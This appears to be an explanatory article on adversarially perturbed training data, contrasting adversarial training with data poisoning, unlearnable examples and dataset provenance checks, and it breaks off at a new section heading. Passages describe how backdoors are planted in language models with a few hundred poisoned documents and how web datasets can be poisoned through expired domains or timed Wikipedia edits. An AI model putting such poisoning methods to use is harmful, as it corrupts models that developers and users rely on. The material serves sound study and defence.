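# Adversarially Perturbed Training Data: Telling Augmentation from Poisoning and Checking Where a Dataset Came From

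## What perturbed training data is, and what counts as checking its origin

Adversarially perturbed training data consists of examples that someone has altered slightly, by computation, to change what a machine-learning model learns from them. A person looking at one usually sees nothing wrong. Engineers make these alterations to harden a model against manipulated inputs. Attackers make them to lower a model's accuracy, cause one particular mistake or plant a hidden behaviour. Both groups can use the same algorithm with the same settings. Anyone who builds, buys or approves a training set containing such examples therefore needs to know where they came from and what their maker wanted, which is hard to tell from the examples alone.

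Much of the early research dealt with classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into classes. A classifier's input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each training example pairs an input with a label, the class that a person or program assigned to it. The model computes its answer from the input and a set of adjustable numbers called weights. A formula called the loss compares that answer with the label and returns a number that is small if the model confidently gives the labelled answer and large if it confidently gives another. A training program calculates the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The program repeats this many times over the training set, without checking whether the labels are true or the inputs are genuine.

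*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input changed slightly, by computation, so that a model misclassifies it while a person sees no relevant difference. Researchers usually quantify "slightly" with a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any one input value. A typical budget for images is 8/255. Ordinary image files record brightness in levels from 0 to 255, so each value can change by up to eight levels.

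### A classifier flipped by hand

Suppose a sorting machine takes four colour readings of a tomato, each between 0 and 1, multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results. If the total is above zero, the machine classes the tomato as ripe. One ripe tomato scores 0.20, which is correct. Now let every reading move by at most 0.03, a little under 8/255. To lower the score, reduce the readings with positive weights and raise those with negative weights:

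| Reading | Weight | Original value | Adds to score | Altered value | Adds to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Second | −1 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| Third | 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| Fourth | −2 | 0.60 | −1.20 | 0.63 | −1.26 |
| Score | | | 0.20 | | −0.04 |

The machine now classes the tomato as unripe. Each of the four readings can move up or down by 0.03, which gives sixteen combinations, and only this one takes the score below zero. Raising all four gives a score of 0.26. Random noise of the same size would therefore almost always leave the classification unchanged.

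Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why small changes can shift a classifier's score further as the number of inputs grows. If a linear classifier has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the best-aimed change within the budget shifts the score by ε × *m* × *n*. For the tomato that is 0.03 × 2 × 4 = 0.24. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so with the same average weight, changing each by about 0.00004 would produce the same shift. (Models with more inputs tend to have smaller weights, so this overstates the effect, but the shift still grows with the number of inputs.) They also tested this on a real linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at a budget of 0.25. That is a large budget, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people could still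 read them easily.

Neural networks are not linear, so the best direction changes as the input moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the direction after each one. In the notation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, one step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\right)$$

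Here *x* is the original input, *xᵗ* the input after *t* steps, *y* the label, θ the weights and *L* the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ*L* gives the direction in which changing each input value raises the loss. The function sgn keeps only the gradient's sign, and α is the step size. *S* is the set of changes that the budget permits, and the projection Π brings any value outside it back in. *Adversarial*, a set of lecture notes (Wong, 2022), implements the projection in code simply by clamping every change to the range from −ε to ε.

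With a step size of 0.02, the first step on the tomato lowers the score to 0.04. A second full step would move each reading 0.04 from its starting value, which is over budget, so the projection cuts the change back to 0.03 and the score falls to −0.04. Further steps don't lower it. Over these two steps, a standard loss for the label "ripe", log(1 + e^(−score)), rises from 0.60 to 0.71. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the weights and lower the loss, while PGD keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input to raise it.

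Projected gradient descent (PGD) isn't guaranteed to find the worst possible change to a neural network's input. But when Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better.

The weakness does not depend on a flaw in the training data either. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that convolutional networks (a standard design for images) have adversarial examples even when their weights are random. For an input of *d* values, most of them not close to zero, a single gradient step finds one with probability at least 0.95, at a distance on the order of 1/√*d* of the input's length. With 3,072 values, that is about 2% times a constant. The proof requires a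 fixed number of layers, limits on their widths and a smooth activation function, which excludes the common ReLU. It also assumes random weights, which a trained network does not have.

Someone who wants to perturb data does not need the model that will later train on it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* found that adversarial examples computed against one network tend to fool others too, including networks with a different number of layers or different training data. The crafting model, which is the model used to compute the perturbations, can be any model that person has available.

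### When the altered copy becomes training data

So far the altered tomato is only an input to a trained model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified *testing* sample. Once the altered sample is saved in a training file with a label, it can be used for either augmentation or poisoning.

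Data augmentation means adding altered copies of training examples, such as cropped or mirrored photographs, with correct labels to improve the model. Adversarial training extends this by using correctly labeled adversarial examples, which a program recomputes against the current model at each training step. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that ordinary augmentation uses changes expected in use, whereas adversarial examples hardly ever occur naturally and are included to expose the model's errors. The program gives each adversarial example the label of its parent example, the unaltered original, without anyone reviewing it, on the assumption that so small a change cannot have altered the right answer.

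Data poisoning means manipulating training data so that the resulting model behaves as the manipulator wants. Researchers disagree about exactly where it begins, but the tomato example shows that augmentation and poisoning can differ only in the label. If the sorting machine takes one training step on the altered readings, with a step size of 0.1, the original tomato's score rises from 0.20 to 0.25 when the label is "ripe" and falls to 0.15 when it is "unripe".

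Poisoners have three broad aims, and an ordinary accuracy test is good at catching only one of them, the availability attack, which lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs generally. Vassilev and colleagues recount an early case from 2008 in which researchers padded spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail, so that a filter trained on it began to block legitimate messages. Targeted poisoning aims to cause one chosen error, or a handful, and leaves the rest of the model's behaviour intact, so a test set that lacks the chosen inputs will miss it.

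The remaining aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes the usual method. The attacker adds the trigger to some training examples and labels them with a class of the attacker's choice, so the model learns a strong correlation between the trigger and that class. When the attacker later adds the trigger to an input, the model predicts that class. The trigger is a planted shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training set but not in the world, and that the model learns in place of the real task. Shortcuts also arise by accident. If one camera with a scratched lens took all the pictures of ripe tomatoes, a model could learn to look for the scratch.

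A backdoor can require very little poisoned data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding poisoned documents meant to make the models produce gibberish in response to a trigger. A hundred of these documents were too few, but 250 created a working backdoor at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, and the poison made up only 0.00016% of its training tokens (the fragments of words that such models process). Producing gibberish is a crude behaviour, chosen because it is easy to measure. Still, the result suggests that a supplier's assurance that 99.99% of a dataset is clean does not rule out a backdoor.

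Poisoners also differ in what they alter. Label flipping gives examples wrong labels and leaves the inputs alone. Clean-label poisoning alters the inputs while every label still looks right to a person. It suits an attacker who cannot choose the labels. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared collection but antivirus software assigns the label. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples than backdoors with changed labels, but a reviewer who compares pictures with labels has almost no chance of noticing clean-label poison, whereas they have a fair chance of noticing a flipped label.

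### How altered examples get in

The most innocent source of perturbed data is the developer's own pipeline. Augmentation scripts and adversarial training produce perturbed copies by design, and if someone saves them without a note, a colleague who finds them a year later may not know what they are. Insiders and network intruders can also get into the same pipeline. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with the FBI and cybersecurity agencies from four countries, tells organisations to guard against both from the moment they take data in.

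Few organisations can afford to collect and label all their data themselves, so many buy from vendors. A bought dataset may also contain bad material, through carelessness or malice. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* notes that a buyer who outsources the training as well may never learn what data the contractor used. Annotators, who write or label examples, affect the data more directly. Developers of language models rely on large numbers of them for the later stages of training. Souly and colleagues point out that an adversary could become one of them, though researchers have studied the feasibility of this much less than that of poisoning the web.

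An attacker can poison data on the web without any access to the developer. Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and whoever buys an expired domain on the list controls what later downloaders receive from it. According to NSA guidance, buying enough domains for effective poisoning would cost roughly 1,000 US dollars in many cases, and 60 dollars for one dataset of captioned images. Wikipedia publishes snapshots at known times, so a vandal can edit pages just before the copy is made, leaving moderators too little time to revert the changes. According to the same guidance, this could poison as much as 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

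Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, showed that attackers can poison the pretraining data of language models through public discussion sections on web pages they don't control. They also built a method to estimate how much of the poison survives crawling and filtering, which earlier studies had tended to ignore. Some people now openly serve corrupted text to crawlers as a protest. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examined the tools for doing this and found that people discussing them disagreed about whether they work. In eleven threads, people asserted that the output gets past the filters on training data, while in sixteen they expected the filters to remove it. Poisoning the later stages of training is harder for an outsider because, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) observes, it requires access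 to some part of the developer's pipeline.

Training data can also come from other models. A developer who uses one model to label or write examples for another can pass on whatever the first model learned, including anything it learned from poisoned data, and may have no way to inspect the first model's training data. The NSA warns that a model trained on scraped data can cause unintended behaviour in models that others build using it.

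### Where it came from, and whether it looks odd

A provenance record is a verifiable account of where each example came from and what anyone did to it, with names and dates. Formats vary, but the main elements are fairly standard. The NSA recommends a signed database that lets people add entries but not alter old ones undetected. It also recommends cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if the file does. When a developer permanently stores an augmented copy, it should get its own entry describing the changes.

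Checking such a record is different from searching the data for anomalies. The evidence for where an example came from lies mostly outside the example, in logs, signatures and hashes, whereas a statistical filter looks for odd content by comparing each example with the rest. The two checks often give different results. A filter may flag an engineer's PGD copies even though the developer ordered them, and miss good clean-label poison because it looks ordinary. A signature can show that a file has not changed since the vendor signed it, but not that the file was free of poison when it was signed. For pages that a crawler picked up, there is often no trusted original to compare with.

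The NSA's guidance warns that malicious actors may insert adversarial examples into datasets, and a few pages later it recommends adding small variations of existing samples so that clean data outnumbers poisoned data. The altered tomato labeled "ripe" fits both descriptions. To tell which one applies, a buyer would want to know its parent example, the model used to craft it, the perturbation budget, who or what supplied the label, who ran the program, and for which training run, but the file contains only four numbers and the label.

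## How the same perturbation can strengthen a model or ruin it

An engineer who wants a more robust model and an attacker who wants a useless one can both start by running projected gradient descent (PGD) on a set of training images and keeping the original labels. The engineer computes new perturbations at every training step, while the attacker computes them once, saves the images and lets somebody else train on them. The engineer's model usually loses several points of accuracy on ordinary images but becomes much more accurate on adversarially perturbed ones. A model trained only on the attacker's images can do worse than random guessing.

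### Adversarial training, step by step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss small even after the worst change that the budget permits. Mądry and colleagues wrote this goal as a minimum over a maximum, which Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*, restate. With δ for the perturbation, it reads

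$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximum is the attack: for each example *x* with label *y*, find the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is the training: find weights θ that make this worst loss small on average over the data *D*. No program can solve either problem exactly for a neural network, so in practice it alternates between them:

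1. It takes a small batch of clean examples with their labels.
2. It holds the weights still and runs a few PGD steps on each input. Xie and colleagues, for instance, used five steps of 1/255 with a budget of 4/255.
3. It gives each altered input the label of its parent example.
4. It adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered batch.
5. It throws the altered inputs away and starts again with another batch and the new weights.

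For the tomato-sorting machine, the direction of the worst change depends on the signs of the weights. If training pushed the second weight from −1 to above zero, raising the second reading would make the tomato look riper, and the old altered copy would no longer be the worst case. A neural network's weak directions shift throughout training, so old copies become outdated. Making new copies on each pass also stops the model from relying on one fixed pattern.

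The attack used in training has to be strong enough to expose real weaknesses. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) adversarially trained language models from the open Pythia family to recognise spam. When the attack was a gradient-guided search for harmful tokens, all 16 runs cut its success rate to 10% or less while staying within two points of their original accuracy. No model of any size reached that target when trained against a weaker attack that used random tokens.

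### What robustness costs

Adversarial training reduced accuracy more in image classifiers than in those spam classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinarily trained ones. Where a figure existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust models were less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The gap was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 8.5 on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and over a million photographs. The perturbation budget was 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. In a wider comparison that also used closely related architectures, only two robust models beat their baselines, each by about 0.4 points.

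Bunzel took the baselines from published results and did not retrain each model both ways, so differences in training recipes make the individual gaps less precise. The overall direction is still hard to doubt. But greater robustness does not always come with lower accuracy. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 93.65% on clean images, compared with 87.49% for all 98 CIFAR-10 models.

The result depends heavily on the training method. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) reports results for two models that identify where a photograph was taken. After three epochs (passes over the data), plain adversarial training had lowered their ordinary accuracy by 9.5 and 6.9 points, while the paper's modified method had lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4. When the loss was limited to five points, plain adversarial training never produced a robust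 model, while the modified method produced models that still found the right place for 47.3% and 55.3% of attacked photographs.

Adversarial training also requires more computation. Each PGD step is about as much work as an ordinary training step, so using five of them makes training roughly six times as much work. Some variants are faster. For example, a method in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) needed about a third less time per epoch on CIFAR-10 than TRADES-AWP, an established competitor. For language-model classifiers, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* estimates how the compute needed to reach the 10% target grows with scale. The exponent was 0.35 for film reviews and 0.40 for a password-matching task, where 1 would mean that compute grows in proportion to scale. These estimates are rough, with a range of 0.15 to 0.54 for the reviews.

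### When adversarial examples raise ordinary accuracy

Xie and colleagues suspected that accuracy falls because clean and adversarial images behave like data from two different sources. They first trained models on adversarial images, then on clean ones. EfficientNet-B3, a mid-sized image network, scored 81.7% on ImageNet after ordinary training and 78.2% after purely adversarial training. Finishing on clean images brought it within 0.2 points of its score from ordinary training. The larger EfficientNet-B7, trained the same way, scored 0.3 points higher than it did with ordinary training.

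Their full method, AdvProp, normalises clean and adversarial images separately. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch. If half the batch is adversarial, that mean and variance describe neither half well. AdvProp therefore adds a second set of these layers. For each clean batch, the program computes adversarial copies, sends the clean images through the main set and the copies through the second, adds the two losses and updates the weights both routes share. After training, the engineer discards the second set.

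AdvProp raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on ImageNet from 84.5% to 85.2%. The gains were much larger on difficult images, including 7.0 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. Networks smaller than EfficientNet-B4 gained at most 0.4 points on ordinary ImageNet, so the benefit seems to require spare capacity.

Other researchers extended the idea to semi-supervised training, where many examples have no label, and to models that combine pictures with text for tasks such as answering questions about an image. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists gains in both. AdvProp still required a lot of computation. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that simply cutting training to 15 epochs made it far less accurate, and instead redesigns the parts that need the heavy computation.

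AdvProp relies on a marker that identifies adversarial images so that the training program can process them separately from clean ones. According to Xie and colleagues, sending both kinds through the same layers generally gives lower accuracy than training on clean images alone. A supplier who merges perturbed copies into a dataset and drops the marker therefore removes the information that made them useful.

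### The same algorithm as a poison

Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, studied what happens when somebody computes the perturbations once and a new model trains on the result. Their poisoner can alter every training image but does not know the architecture or settings of the victim's model. Ideally, the poisoner would choose the perturbations that leave the finished model with the highest possible loss on clean images. That would mean tracing the effect of every pixel through the victim's entire training run, which is infeasible for a neural network. Fowl and colleagues solved a much simpler problem:

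$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; \sum_{i} L\big(F(x_i+\delta_i;\,\theta^*),\, y_i\big)$$

*F* with weights θ* is the crafting model, which they trained on clean data and then froze. Apart from the frozen weights, this is the inner maximum of adversarial training. They ran 250 steps of PGD and saved every perturbed image under its original label. In a class-targeted version, they perturbed every image in a class towards the same other class, for example every "dog" towards "cat". Since every label still looks right to a person, both versions are clean-label availability attacks.

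They then trained a new ResNet-18, a common image network, on the altered images and tested it on clean ones:

| Training images | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Untargeted, ε = 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Untargeted, ε = 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Class-targeted, ε = 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Class-targeted, ε = 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

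Random noise with a budget of 8/255 left CIFAR-10 accuracy at 90.52%, so the damage comes from the direction of the perturbations. Four other architectures trained on the untargeted images scored between 6.11% and 10.98%, while guessing would score 10%. Untargeted poisons vary in strength, and Fowl and colleagues say that they reported one of their better sets. On ImageNet, the class-targeted version is far stronger. They suggest that this is because untargeted PGD pushes images from a thousand classes into relatively few, so the perturbations carry little information about the label and the new model does not use them.

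The damage also depends on how the poisoner crafts the perturbations. The ResNet-18 scored 16.53% when the attack used 50 PGD steps instead of 250, and 76.35% when it used a single step. With perturbations crafted on four other ordinary networks, it scored between 9.71% and 18.53%. But it still reached 81.79% when the crafting model had been adversarially trained.

The damage to overall accuracy nearly disappears if part of the training set is clean. Fowl and colleagues compared training on the clean part alone with training on the clean part plus untargeted poison at 8/255:

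| Clean share of the full set | CIFAR-10, clean part only | CIFAR-10, with poison | ImageNet, clean part only | ImageNet, with poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |

A victim who threw out the poisoned images would end up with much the same model. When only a tenth of the data is clean, keeping them helps a little.

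But an average over all classes can hide a large loss in a few of them. In a face-recognition test, Fowl and colleagues perturbed every training photograph of 50 people and none of the photographs of the other 10,525. Accuracy on the 50 fell from 86% to 8%.

They also tried several defences against the class-targeted CIFAR-10 poison at 8/255:

| Defence | What it does | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Renews perturbations at every step | 83.01% |
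| Differentially private training | Clips gradients and adds noise to them | 24.61% |
| Mixup | Blends pairs of images and their labels | 15.86% |
| Gaussian smoothing | Blurs the images | 11.94% |
| CutMix | Pastes patches of one image into another | 10.09% |
| Cutout | Blanks out part of each image | 8.11% |
| Random noise | Adds noise with the same budget | 6.55% |

Ordinary augmentation barely helped here. Adversarial training recovered most of the accuracy, though later attackers have tried to defeat this defense. It also has its usual drawbacks. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training on clean data.

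### Why a dog with faint cat features does so much harm

Images that look fine and carry correct labels would seem to be good training data. An explanation for the damage comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number *f*(*x*) that one can compute from an input. With two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

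$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if this remains true, for some positive γ, after the worst change in the permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Some features are useful but not robust. They help predict the label of ordinary images, but a tiny perturbation can reverse them. A person may not see these features at all. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish them from robust features, since using either kind lowers the loss.

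To show that fragile features carry real information about the classes, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which most labels look wrong. They chose another class for each CIFAR-10 image, perturbed the image until an ordinary classifier assigned it that class, and saved it under the new label, so a picture of a dog might be labeled "cat". When the new classes were chosen at random, a new model trained on these images still classified 63.3% of clean test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training.

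With random relabelling, the perturbation might have nudged robust features slightly towards the new label, and the model could have learned from those. A version with a fixed rule for swapping classes rules this out, because the visible features of each picture then consistently point to the wrong answer. The model still reached 43.7% accuracy, so it must have learned a lot from features people cannot see.

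Fowl and colleagues' poison reverses this arrangement. The visible features agree with the label and the fragile ones don't:

1. The poisoner takes a photograph of a dog and perturbs it until the crafting model answers "cat". A person still sees a dog, but the image now carries faint cat features.
2. The poisoner saves it under its original label, "dog".
3. In picture after picture, faint cat features appear together with the label "dog", so each training step strengthens the link between them.
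4. After training, somebody shows the model a clean photograph of a cat. It contains the usual faint cat features, and the model answers "dog".

The dog's shape still points to the right answer, so the model could in principle rely on that. A small calculation shows why it may not. Suppose a program reduces each picture to two numbers, shape and texture, and that both are +1 for a clean dog and −1 for a clean cat. Shape is robust. Texture is the sum of many faint details, so a perturbation within the budget can push it to −3 in a dog and +3 in a cat. A linear classifier starts with both weights at zero and takes one training step of size 0.2 on perturbed pictures with correct labels, using the same loss as the tomato machine. Its weights become 0.1 for shape and −0.3 for texture:

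| Picture | Shape | Texture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed dog | 1 | −3 | 1.0 | Dog |
| Perturbed cat | −1 | 3 | −1.0 | Cat |
| Clean dog | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | Cat |
| Clean cat | −1 | −1 | 0.2 | Dog |

The classifier gets every training picture right and every clean picture wrong. More training on the same pictures only increases both weights by the same factor. If we add some clean pictures to the training set, reversed texture no longer fits every picture. The clean pictures have a high loss, so continued training moves the weights towards using shape alone, which fits both kinds. In this toy case, that eventually happens even if only one training picture in ten is clean.

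Real networks have far more than two features, but several of Fowl and colleagues' results fit this account. The poisoned ResNet-18 classified 99.99% of its perturbed training images correctly but only 6.16% of their clean originals. With class-targeted poison, the new model confused exactly the classes that the crafting model had confused. The strongest evidence is that accuracy rose from 6.25% to 75.69% when they kept the untargeted images but replaced each label with the crafting model's probabilities for all ten classes. With only the crafting model's top prediction as the label, accuracy was 78.98%. A victim normally can't repair the data this way, because it requires the crafting model.

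Fowl and colleagues tested whether training on the relabelled images merely copied the crafting model's decisions, regardless of what the images showed. They labelled pictures of house numbers with the crafting model's predictions and trained a new ResNet-18 on them. It reached only 30.19% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In another test, they relabelled class-targeted poison and removed every picture of a cat. The model trained on the remaining images could still recognise clean cats, which it had learned to do only from perturbed pictures of other things.

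Fragile features also help explain why poison crafted on one network works on another, since networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features. But these features don't account for every adversarial example. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues themselves cite perturbations that another researcher designed not to transfer, and a new model trained on them could not learn a good classifier. So an example that fools the model it was crafted on may not be strong poison for a different one.

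### Unlearnable examples and the shortcut explanation

Perturbations can also ruin a training set by lowering the loss. In 2021 Huang and colleagues introduced unlearnable examples, images that look normal to people but are meant to be useless for training. Their purpose was to protect personal photographs from companies that scrape the web. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, write the objective as

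$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

This is the objective of adversarial training with the inner maximum changed to a minimum. A program trains a stand-in model on the perturbed images for a few steps, adjusts the perturbations to lower the model's loss further, and repeats until the loss is very low. The original idea was that a model with almost no loss has almost nothing left to learn. In Fowl and colleagues' comparison, a ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 19.85% on clean CIFAR-10.

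Perturbations that raise the loss and perturbations that lower it have surprisingly similar effects. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for a common property. They separated the perturbations from the images, gave each perturbation the label of its image, and trained a linear model on the perturbations alone. The model fitted 100% of the error-minimising perturbations, 100% of the class-targeted adversarial ones and 91.5% of the untargeted ones, whereas a linear model trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fits only 49.9% of them. The perturbations are therefore almost linearly separable by class, which means that a weighted sum of their pixel values is nearly enough to identify the label, and a model in training can use them as a shortcut.

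Yu and colleagues then tested whether a shortcut alone is enough to lower accuracy. They generated simple, linearly separable patterns without attacking any model, and these lowered accuracy about as much as the computed perturbations did. Generating them for ImageNet took seconds, while earlier methods took dozens of hours. In *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021) had obtained a similar effect with an even cruder method, setting an average of 22 out of 3,072 pixel values to maximum brightness in a random pattern specific to each class. The best accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 dropped from above 70% to at most 40%.

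The damage depends on what the stand-in model has learned. In *Generative Poisoning Using Random Discriminators*, van Vlijmen, Kolmus and colleagues (2022) trained a generator to produce loss-lowering perturbations against a fixed stand-in classifier. The perturbations reduced the victim's accuracy by only 2% when that classifier was well trained, but accuracy fell to 10.45% when it was untrained and random. They conjecture that a trained classifier leads the generator towards genuine features of the correct class, which are harmless to learn, while a random one leads it towards arbitrary patterns.

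Recent work has made the method much faster. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026) used a linear classifier to craft perturbations that make the label easy for that classifier to predict while obscuring the image information it could otherwise have used. They produced a full set for CIFAR-10 in about 41 seconds, compared with more than 15 hours for one earlier method. Training on the perturbed images cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77%. When they added randomly chosen training perturbations to clean test images, the model predicted the perturbation's class 96.36% of the time, regardless of what the image showed.

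*SoK* (2026), a survey of data that resists learning, covers shortcuts in three-dimensional shapes and text as well as photographs. One text method targets classifiers, and another inserts random tokens into documents to increase a language model's errors when it generates text.

### Where the shortcut explanation falls short

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports a counterexample. It repeats the linear test on more kinds of perturbation, including autoregressive ones, in which a fixed formula computes each pixel's change from its neighbours. A linear model fitted only 39.58% of the autoregressive perturbations, compared with 53.88% of clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images scored just 13.77%, so a perturbation can ruin a model without being linearly separable. A small two-layer convolutional network can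 still classify these perturbations, so "simple" may be a better description than "linear".

They also questioned whether poisoned models learn only shortcuts. They froze all but the final layer of a poisoned network and retrained that layer on 5,000 clean images. A network poisoned with Fowl and colleagues' images reached 69.99% accuracy, against 35.97% for one with random weights, so it had evidently learned useful features. Retraining the final layer is still a poor way to rescue the network, because a similar number of clean images was enough to train a model from scratch to 82.30% in Fowl and colleagues' experiments. Networks trained with some other perturbations learned far less that was useful. One poisoned with error-minimising patterns that were identical for all images of a class reached 34.09%, slightly worse than random weights.

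The timing of changes during training supports the same conclusion. Dang and colleagues found that a model trained on unlearnable images improves on clean test images for about three epochs, then its training accuracy rises sharply while its test accuracy collapses. They attribute this to the network learning both the pictures and the perturbations at first, until its early layers lock on to the perturbations and pass the error to the later ones. Van Vlijmen and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted method, with test accuracy peaking at 50.52% after two epochs and ending at 9.14%.

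The shortcut account explains why such different perturbations can all dominate training, but it doesn't explain everything adversarial poison does. Relabelled images can teach a model about real cats, which wouldn't happen if the perturbations were only meaningless patterns attached to each class. Adversarial perturbations appear to be easy to learn and also to contain real information about the wrong class.

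### What separates the two uses

The CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 can be compared directly. The adversarial training figure comes from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, whose ordinary model scored 94.37%, and the others are from Fowl and colleagues. All the perturbations have a budget of 8/255.

| Training images | Perturbations | Share altered | Label matches what a person sees | Label matches the crafting model's answer | Accuracy on clean images |
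|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Renewed | All | Yes | Often not | 87.16% |
| Adversarial poison | Fixed | All | Yes | No | 6.25% |
| Adversarial poison, half clean | Fixed | Half | Yes | No | 92.20% |
| Relabelled poison | Fixed | All | No | Yes | 75.69% |
| Unlearnable examples | Fixed | All | Yes | Yes | 19.85% |

Renewing the perturbations makes the largest difference when every image is altered. A fixed perturbation can serve as a lasting clue to the label, whereas if perturbations are renewed during training, the next round of PGD targets any clue the model has started to depend on. Saving perturbations to a file fixes them, so a buyer never receives renewed ones, and an engineer's saved copies can act as poison if somebody trains on them without their parent examples. How harmful they are depends on details that the images don't show, above all the model used to craft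 them. Copies made late in adversarial training come from a fairly robust model, and Fowl and colleagues' test with such a model suggests that they would do little damage. Copies made with many PGD steps against an ordinary classifier could ruin a model trained on them.

Label agreement alone is a poor guide. A reviewer who compares pictures with labels would accept the poison that leads to 6.25% accuracy and reject the relabelled set that leads to 75.69%. Comparing labels with the predictions of the model used to craft the perturbations would expose adversarial poison but not unlearnable examples, whose labels match both the picture and the model's prediction.

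That leaves the share of altered data. Liu and colleagues offer a reason why partly perturbed sets do so little harm to accuracy. They found that the average gradients from clean and perturbed examples are nearly at right angles, so learning from one hardly disturbs learning from the other. If a share α of the data is perturbed and η is the size of the training step, the loss on clean data, *L*꜀, changes in one step by approximately

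$$-\eta\,(1-\alpha)\,\lVert\nabla_\theta L_c(\theta)\rVert^2$$

The perturbed examples slow learning on clean data but don't reverse it. In their experiments, accuracy plunged only when they perturbed more than 80% of the set, which left too few clean images. The perturbed share within each class also matters. When they perturbed all of a single class, accuracy fell mostly on that class, as it did for the 50 people in the face-recognition test.

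Training on an even mix of clean and perturbed images can make a model more vulnerable to attack, which an ordinary accuracy test misses. Liu and colleagues trained one model on a set with half its images perturbed and another on the clean half alone. On clean images, the mixed-data model scored 89.73% and the clean-data model 87.69%, so the perturbed images seemed to help slightly. Under a single-step adversarial attack with a budget of 2/255, the mixed-data model fell to 22.13% and the clean-data model to 38.23%.

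## When labels are changed: mistakes, attacks and deliberate counterexamples

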